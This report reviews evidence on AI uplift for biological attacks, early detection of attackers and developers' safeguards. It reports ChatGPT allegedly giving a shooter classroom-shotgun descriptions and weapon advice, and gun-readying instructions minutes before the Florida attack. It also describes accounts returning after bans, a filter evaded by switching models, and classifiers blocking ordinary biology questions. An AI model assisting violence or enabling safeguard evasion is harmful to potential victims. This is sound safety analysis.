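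On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts scored 22 per cent. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and experts scored 33 per cent. The best model scored 49 per cent on the molecular biology test when working alone, so the novices' involvement lowered the score.

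This makes it hard to say what the novices had gained. Their answers often contained text written by a model, which they may not have understood. They were also overconfident. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time. Confident mistakes do more harm in a laboratory, where one can waste weeks of work, than on a test.

AI showed no benefit on one set of problems, a long virology exercise on which people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of AI's help on the other problems may have been in finding the right information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result may be unreliable.

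The study has other weaknesses. Ten people did all the written work, and some participants had already tested language models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI. According to the paper's summary, 89.6 per cent of the AI users reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. But that figure includes everyone who gave no sign of difficulty in what they wrote, even if they had met a refusal and not mentioned it.

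### A pilot with ten people

The first laboratory studies were too small to prove much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

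Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a lead that big about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and two without by the paper's counts, although its text also gives the figure without AI as three. An expert helped people in both groups when they got stuck.

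The team's observations may be more useful than the totals. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. The model they switched to did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Half were studying a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

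Between late June and late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI beforehand.

The five tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but not how. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who graded the results did not know which group each participant was in.

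The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

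The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Outside forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. These forecasters included 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. All of them overestimated how well the novices would do, and they overestimated the help from AI even more. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

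The other results mostly lean towards AI, but not by much:

- In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a lead of at least this size would appear about 6 per cent of the time, just outside the usual cut-off of 5 per cent.
- Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, which is inside the cut-off. But dropping out may itself have depended on how the work was going, so this comparison is less trustworthy.
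- The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner, and needed fewer attempts.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because a person who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next.

Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and this is probably the best single figure from the trial. The interval includes no effect, and it makes a tenfold effect on a typical task very hard to believe, at least for those models and those people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

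As the weeks went by, participants with access to AI came to find it less helpful than they had at the start, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than people who used it less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

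The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, find a supplier or join the steps together, and some of the tasks were simpler. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined person might keep going for a year, though Righetti expects that few would.

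Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, assumed in his higher estimate of the risk that AI would enable an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus. The trial gives little support for a gain that large from mid-2025 models. Based on its counts, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about ten percentage points lower to seven points higher than without it. But science graduates know more than most of the participants did, and his estimate was not meant to cover only mid-2025 models.

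### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, challenged the widespread view that the trial proved biology depends on practical skill a chatbot can't teach. They had read the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so an AI model should be most useful at this stage.

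Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. On those numbers, most of the people who requested materials had a good plan but failed in the lab.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked. The models had often given incorrect advice and handled vague questions poorly.

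Of the 29 people whose approach was workable, 12 succeeded. That is 41 per cent, about twice the rate in the original count. This is the upper end of what the evidence allows, because excluding the 31 people with unworkable approaches removes only failures. Some of those 31, perhaps most, would have failed at the bench anyway, since someone careful enough to choose the right pieces is probably careful with their hands too. If none of them could have done the physical work, the success rate with perfect advice would have been 12 in 60, or 20 per cent.

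The reanalysis therefore explains only part of the failure. Bad advice probably ruined some people's chance of success, but 17 of the 29 who had a workable approach still failed. The reanalysis also covers only one of the three core tasks, and good advice on that task would not have enabled anyone to complete the others.

The difference matters for the future because bad advice is much easier to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect a new trial could show more uplift.

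### What newer models can do

There seems to be no published laboratory trial in which novices used models from late 2026, so for now the evidence about newer models comes from tests of the models themselves.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories. It showed the agents what the scientists had known at the time and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. The grading compares each answer with what the laboratory decided, though other choices may sometimes have been sensible too. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that a model had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply that hint, but a novice probably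 couldn't.

AI also helps trained scientists less in the laboratory than at their desks, although they use it a great deal, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test built on raw data from 100 routine tasks. Older benchmarks mostly use tidy charts and images from published papers, but real lab work involves many failed experiments and ambiguous images.

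AI is improving faster on the computing side. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to use biology software that until now has mostly required a specialist. They recommend testing whether the agents can also design things with it.

### How much of the skill is tacit?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey, argues that people overestimate how much biological work depends on tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey had models explain how to recover a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

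Brent and McKelvey published this in June 2025, two weeks before the Active Site trial began. The trial tested the claim almost directly for novices, and more than nine in ten of those with AI did not complete even the harmless version. Accurate written guidance was evidently not enough for them. Brent and McKelvey could fairly answer that their "motivated users" would know more or try for longer than a paid student, but the claim would then apply to fewer people.

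SecureBio also thinks that people overstate the barrier. Its paper *When AI outgrows our best scientists* treats the share of a scientist's expertise that nobody could write down as something to measure rather than assume. This approach is useful because experts call a lot of knowledge tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down.

The simplest laboratory job, moving liquid from one container to another, best illustrates the opposing view. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that nearly every step in biology involves liquid, and that people learn to handle it by watching someone else.

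Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher or a chatbot. Specialists had expected it to be difficult, because people normally learn it in person and have to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. DNA assembly went much worse, partly because people made mistakes at a computer. However, most people with a workable plan for that task still failed, and both groups preferred watching videos to reading a chatbot's advice.

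Critics of the "de-skilling" argument have a broader objection that applies even if SecureBio is right about tacit knowledge. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues that a weapons programme has to link many stages and keep an organisation working for years. An analysis from the University of Cambridge adds that designs need repeated real-world testing, and calls the move from computer to physical work "a significant pinch point". Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had money, buildings and a trained virologist.

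No experiment has measured how much AI helps with the whole process, and this would be hard to do ethically, so trials can only test harmless parts of it. If AI removed one of several obstacles, a trial of that part would show large uplift even though the chance of a successful attack barely rose. Trials could also show only small gains at each stage while the chance of a successful attack rose a lot, because the gains multiply. If the stages were independent, a tool that made each of five stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make the whole sequence more than five times as likely to succeed.

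Machines may also take over some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe AI-controlled robots that have cultured cells about as well as people do by hand. For now, such equipment belongs to well-funded laboratories, and a lone attacker is unlikely to own it. But anyone who could get access to it would need less tacit knowledge.

### Who gains most?

Chan and colleagues think people with a basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because the training helps them ask precise questions and notice a bad answer. They expect experts to gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting, and people from neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in what they know. In one study they cite, junior researchers edited genes successfully with an AI system that planned the work.

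The Active Site trial doesn't confirm this. Participants with more experience of biology did not benefit noticeably more from AI in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. But all the participants were beginners, so the differences in experience between them were smaller than the difference between a student and a graduate.

The answer also depends on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000, and a biology graduate's from 100 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000. The novice's chance grows fivefold and the graduate's only doubles, but AI would add 100 successes among 1,000 graduates and only four among 1,000 novices. Amodei worries about people like the novice. If AI mostly helps people like the graduate, who seldom want to kill, the danger grows more slowly than he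 fears.

Organised groups may gain more from AI than individuals, for the reasons that Boko Haram's AI units illustrate. An insider with a laboratory job may need little help from it.

### The scientists whom Anthropic banned

Experiments on what people could do with AI don't show what anyone is actually doing with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used the company's model Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

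The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. All five cases involved research that could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons, and several had links to governments. In one case, a grant application presented the researchers as civilians, although a military institute would carry out the work.

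Anthropic's automatic filter stopped some of this. In May 2026 it blocked requests for help with that grant application, which proposed making a virus more dangerous to study it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people running the service behind them returned within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the research. In another case the filter kept a researcher from using the stronger models. The researcher instead exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the weaker models' help to be mostly clerical.

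The filter did not stop the other three. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The other two involved toxins. The filter let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge new research by specialists. Anthropic later banned these accounts, in at least two cases for using Claude from a country it does not serve.

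These cases are weak evidence that AI gives anyone new skills. The scientists already knew how to do their work, and Claude mostly helped them plan, analyze and write faster. Only Anthropic has seen the conversations, so nobody else can check its estimates of how much Claude helped. The company says the cases do not show an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

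Anthropic says that tests showed its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

None of the five cases involves a novice or anyone who said they wanted to kill. This doesn't show that such people aren't trying, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, and a beginner who openly asks for a weapon and is refused would not be very notable.

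## Can would-be attackers be identified before they act?

Teachers, police and AI companies have noticed some attackers months or years before they struck. Many attackers also tell somebody what they are planning. But far more people say alarming things and never hurt anyone, which makes it difficult to identify the people who will attack.

### From grievance to attack

Specialists in behavioural threat assessment try to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence. They usually work in teams that combine mental health and police experience, and they collect information from relatives, teachers, colleagues and official records. They focus on what someone is doing rather than on what type of person they are, because most angry, isolated young men are harmless.

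In a common model of how people become attackers, a person starts with a grievance, comes to see violence as the answer, researches and plans an attack, and then prepares for it, for example by getting a weapon. People can stop or turn back at any point. A threat assessment team may worry less about someone who rants about a former boss than about someone who says little but has learned when the boss leaves work, which may be a sign of planning.

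*Leakage* is when a person reveals to someone else an intention to do harm, perhaps in a remark to a friend or a post online. In a 2002 study of 37 school attacks, the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that in 81 per cent of them at least one other person had known the attacker was considering or planning it. In 2018 the FBI reported that 56 per cent of 63 active shooters had leaked their intent.

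Both studies started with people who had attacked, so they show that many attackers reveal their intentions beforehand, but not what proportion of people who make such statements go on to attack. A teacher worried by a student's statement needs to know that proportion.

Would-be attackers can now reveal their intentions to chatbots. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people use chatbots both to seek validation and to build plans they could not have made alone. A friend or stranger can report a disturbing social media post, but usually only the company that runs a chatbot can see a user's conversation with it.

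### Southport

On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance workshop in Southport, north-west England, with a knife, murdering three girls and trying to murder eight other children and two adults. He had also downloaded instructions for making poison, and later pleaded guilty to producing a biological toxin.

His school had referred him three times between 2019 and 2021 to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Police screen referrals and send suitable cases to Channel, where a panel of local agencies can offer mentoring and other support. The police closed his case each time without sending it there. The local team had concluded that he was "not in danger of being radicalised", according to The MJ, a local government magazine. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), an official review, adds that one assessor had recommended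 gathering more information about him and that nobody did.

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford published its first report in April 2026. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood summarised the findings in her statement to Parliament, *The Southport Inquiry*. Police had turned Rudakubana away because he had no fixed ideology, although the guidance at the time did not require one. They had also considered each referral separately, even though the repeated referrals were themselves a warning.

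Other agencies had warnings too. Police had answered five calls to his home, and he had a conviction for a violent assault. But no agency understood the whole risk or was in charge. Fulford described an "inappropriate merry-go-round" of referrals and assessments, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies*.

A system built to detect ideology did let him through, even though people had noticed him. People without an ideology are often easy to notice, and schools and other services refer a great many of them to Prevent. The problems arose when officials had to decide who was responsible for them.

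Prevention can fail even when the person referred has an ideology. Anderson also examined Ali Harbi Ali, an Islamist whose school referred him in 2014. The Channel programme accepted him, but he hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and the further meetings that police had commissioned never happened. In 2021 he murdered the MP Sir David Amess. Anderson thinks even a faultless programme might not have stopped him.

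### What Britain changed

After Southport, the government asked Jonathan Hall, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the law had gaps. He advised against widening the definition of terrorism but recommended a new offence to close one gap. English law criminalises early steps towards a terrorist attack, but someone who plans alone to kill strangers for no cause commits no equivalent crime until the plan is close to an attempt, unless they break another law while preparing, for instance by making a toxin. Mahmood promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed.

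Anderson recommended that Prevent keep accepting people who are fascinated by mass violence but have no ideology. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson’s ‘Lessons for Prevent’ Report* (June 2026) accepted all his recommendations. New guidance states that a clear ideology is "not mandatory" for a referral, and officers now need a senior colleague's approval to close a repeat case. Nine local authorities also tried monthly meetings to make sure that violent people who leave Prevent reach another service. The meetings covered about 50 cases in a year.

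These changes address the mistakes in Rudakubana's case but do not solve the screening problem. In 2023–24 police judged that 87 per cent of people referred to Prevent were unsuitable for Channel, and most of those decisions were probably right. Channel is also voluntary, so a committed attacker can decline. In October 2026 the inquiry heard that councils still wanted guidance so that they would not have to decide who might be a terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). Fulford's recommendations on people fixated on violence are due in spring 2027.

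### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, so OpenAI banned the account and told nobody.

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two relatives at home and five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police two days later. It also told them about a second account belonging to the shooter, which it said it had discovered only after the attack.

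David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that from the outside it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the deaths. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the company seemed to have cut the user off to limit its own risk. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

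A report from OpenAI might have made a difference, but the police already knew about Van Rootselaar. They had gone to the home in 2023 after a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them. Those weren't the guns used in the attack. The shooter had also been hospitalized involuntarily. An officer who received OpenAI's report might have just filed it with everything else. But a threat assessment team would have wanted to see what the police knew about the fire and the guns together with what OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios.

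Later reports raised a different complaint, about what the chatbot said to the user. It allegedly gave a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to a September 2026 report by The Canadian Press. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that the chatbot joined in violent fantasies and gave advice about weapon accessories. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's product encouraged the user as well as recording the warning signs.

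### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. According to chat logs obtained by a local television station, the alleged shooter, Phoenix Ikner, had talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, what happens to school shooters in court, and when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to make his gun ready to fire and received instructions.

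OpenAI says it learned of the attack, identified an account it believed was his, and passed the information to the police. Florida's attorney general announced an investigation of the company a year later.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had eight months to decide whether to alert police. In the Florida case, reporting the last question would not have helped, because no reviewer could have read it and sent police to the campus within three minutes. The chatbot could have refused to answer, but hunters ask the same question. It was sinister only in light of the earlier questions, so a useful safeguard would have had to connect conversations that look innocent or merely sad when read separately.

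### Which reporting rules followed?

OpenAI changed its own rules first. In late February 2026, it told Canadian ministers that it now consulted mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases and might contact the police even if a user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new rules.

Canada's government then proposed the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Companies would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police, and how often they notify them.

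The bill's chatbot provisions do not require companies to call the police. The regulator would issue guidelines on when they should, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. If those provisions had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI might have had to interrupt the conversations, but it could still have decided to tell nobody. Committee hearings on the bill were nearly over in early December 2026, and amendments were due in the new year, according to the blog post *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026).

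Civil liberties campaigners think the bill already goes too far. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues in the Epoch Times that companies would have to monitor every conversation to find the few that the law covers. He adds that they would report harmless users to avoid fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue. The need for monitoring is hard to dispute, but over-reporting is less certain, because the bill requires companies to interrupt dangerous conversations and lets them decide whether to tell the police.

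Any such rule will also miss some users. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's business plans, which have more than nine million users, largely keep the company from seeing conversations. Nobody monitors open-weight models run on private computers.

### Ninety planners and ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when very few of the people it screens are planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning one. A detector catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 planners and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than 1 per cent of those it flags are planners.

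Human reviewers can greatly improve this. Suppose they read every flagged conversation, keep 90 per cent of those from people planning attacks and dismiss 99 per cent of the rest.

| | Planners | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the detector | 90 | About 10,000 |
| After human review | 81 | About 100 |

Now 45 per cent of the remaining people are planners, which may be enough to justify a call to the police. The reviews might also be affordable. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, so at the same rates the detector would flag about 800,000 people. If it flagged that many each year and each review took ten minutes, about 70 full-time employees could do the work.

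But reviewers can't recover the ten planners the detector missed, and in this example they wrongly dismiss another nine. It is also optimistic to assume that they correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the harmless users, because they see the same text as the detector, and a novelist, a frightened teenager and a murderer may all write similar things. If reviewers dismissed only 90 per cent of the harmless users, 1,000 would remain alongside the 81 planners. To do better, someone has to find out what the flagged users are like offline, and a company has neither the means nor, in most people's view, the right to do that.

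The ratio of false alarms to real attackers is much worse for rarer attacks. If one user in 10 million were planning a biological attack, the same detector and excellent reviewers would probably find that person, but they would also flag about 100 innocent people.

False alarms can do harm. OpenAI said it had to consider the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police sometimes mishandle true ones, though he still thinks companies should be liable if their chatbots encourage violence. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response to each one. Sending armed officers to 10,000 homes would be dangerous, while offering the same number of people a crisis line would cost little and might help some of them.

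### Watching everyone

A system that catches 81 out of 100 people planning attacks would save many lives if the other 19 had knives or guns, but it would be little use if each of them could destroy a city. Bostrom starts from this problem. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future technology might let almost anyone cause mass destruction. If 1,000 people tried to use such a weapon and police stopped 99 per cent of them, the remaining ten would still destroy ten cities.

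Bostrom concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and police able to intervene before nearly any attack. In some cases the system would have to exist before the invention did, because there would be no time to build it afterwards. He argues that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

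Bostrom sketches a system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. The system would blur intimate images and could hide people's identities until they were needed for an investigation, while software and human supervisors would monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom does not claim that his argument settles whether such a system is desirable. He also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories, which would give partial protection while intruding far less on everyone else's privacy.

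The most obvious objection to Bostrom's surveillance proposal is that governments would abuse it. A state able to stop nearly every crime in advance could also stop nearly every protest, strike or opposition party. Bostrom's safeguards might restrain a corrupt officer, but they would do little against a government that controlled the supervisors and could rewrite the software. People would also have nowhere safe to organise against such a government.

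Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose experiences in the Cultural Revolution lead her to betray humanity to aliens. A novel is weak evidence, and the best-known real cases, including Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the Palm Springs bomber, arose in democracies. But few people in totalitarian states have had the freedom to form such groups, so these cases don't refute his claim.

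Ćirković would rather map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. Such a map would at least show whether Bostrom's fears are justified, but it would also be useful to attackers.

Surveillance on this scale would discourage a lot of harmless speech and research. Software that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the world's population would flag about eight million people. Many would be scientists, since a biologist working on a vaccine can look much like one working on a weapon. Some would switch to subjects less likely to be flagged, and the world might then be less prepared for a natural epidemic.

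Any system that relies on what people say will miss an attacker who confides in nobody and works offline. Bostrom's tags would do better because they would record what people did. In that respect, his extreme proposal is more coherent than monitoring everyone's conversations, which would still miss careful planners. But insiders would be hard to identify even with the tags. A camera around Andreas Lubitz's neck would mostly have shown a co-pilot doing his job until he locked the cockpit door.

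## What have AI developers and governments done about it?

Nobody can reliably identify attackers in advance, so AI companies and governments also try to limit what anyone can get from a chatbot or a DNA supplier. Leading AI companies now block many dangerous biology questions, and the strictest also block many harmless ones. Governments have mostly required AI companies to publish their safety plans. The United States also has a new rule on DNA orders, but it does not cover private buyers.

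### Which attacker do the companies have in mind?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen a model's safeguards.

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or maths, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions. OpenAI's "High" threshold, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, concerns help for "novice" actors, but it defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "low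 to medium resourced actors", so it describes attackers by their resources rather than their education.

A science graduate knows more than most of the offenders PERIL counted, and so needs less help from AI to carry out an attack. Companies that plan for a graduate will therefore add safeguards sooner than if they planned for a teenager.

The higher thresholds concern more capable attackers. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). Its current upper threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. Until May 2026 the definition focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Now, to meet it, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification,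 but it looks like a higher bar, since a model could greatly help a team without being able to replace its best scientist.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic first activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger ones. Anthropic therefore needed evidence that the model was safe, and its tests no longer provided that evidence.

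OpenAI took the same precaution that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that its new model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to give novices such help, according to Transformer. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the company's threshold but had reached a lower alert level, and added precautions anyway.

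Waiting for proof would have delayed the safeguards until at least early 2026, when the Active Site laboratory trial reported its results. The trial found little sign of a large effect, so the safeguards probably came before they were needed against complete beginners. But it provided much less evidence about science graduates, the group for whom Anthropic had set its threshold.

Later models have made the upper threshold harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the old wording of CB-2, although the old threshold was also about novel weapons. On 1 September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some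 uncertainty", because it thought the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon.

Outsiders can check only part of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May. Studies with human experts are probably better evidence, but they are slow, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about ten weeks after 5.1.

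As of July 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own threshold. The models may differ, but the companies also use different thresholds and tests, so these labels are a poor way to compare the models.

### Refusals, filters and vetted access

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. Anthropic therefore planned four further layers in 2024:

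- Access controls adjust the rules to suit the user, so that a vetted safety tester can ask more than a member of the public.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, read requests and answers as they appear and block some of them.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards.
- A response team fixes new jailbreaks when someone discovers them.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If two layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only one in 100. In practice, a well-disguised request might get past both.

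Classifiers add to the cost of running a model because they have to run alongside it. Amodei puts them at close to 5 per cent of the total for some of Anthropic's models. He worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money once a competitor does. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise covers only Anthropic's own models, and the company can rewrite its policy.

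Safeguards also hinder scientists. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model, even if it came from a patient who wanted help with test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable for much of their work.

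These subjects are hard to separate into safe and dangerous. Making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a common blood pressure drug, from snake venom.

Anthropic vets people as well as requests. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Vetting should keep out a teenager with a grievance, but it would do less against a trusted insider. Bruce Ivins, who worked in an army biodefence laboratory, would presumably have qualified.

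### What BioTIER measures

SecureBio built a test called BioTIER to measure both kinds of mistake, answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand and sorted into three tiers:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of topics that a model should refuse to discuss with general users.
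- *Biomedical DURC*, short for dual-use research of concern (149 prompts), covers risky topics that verified researchers may need.
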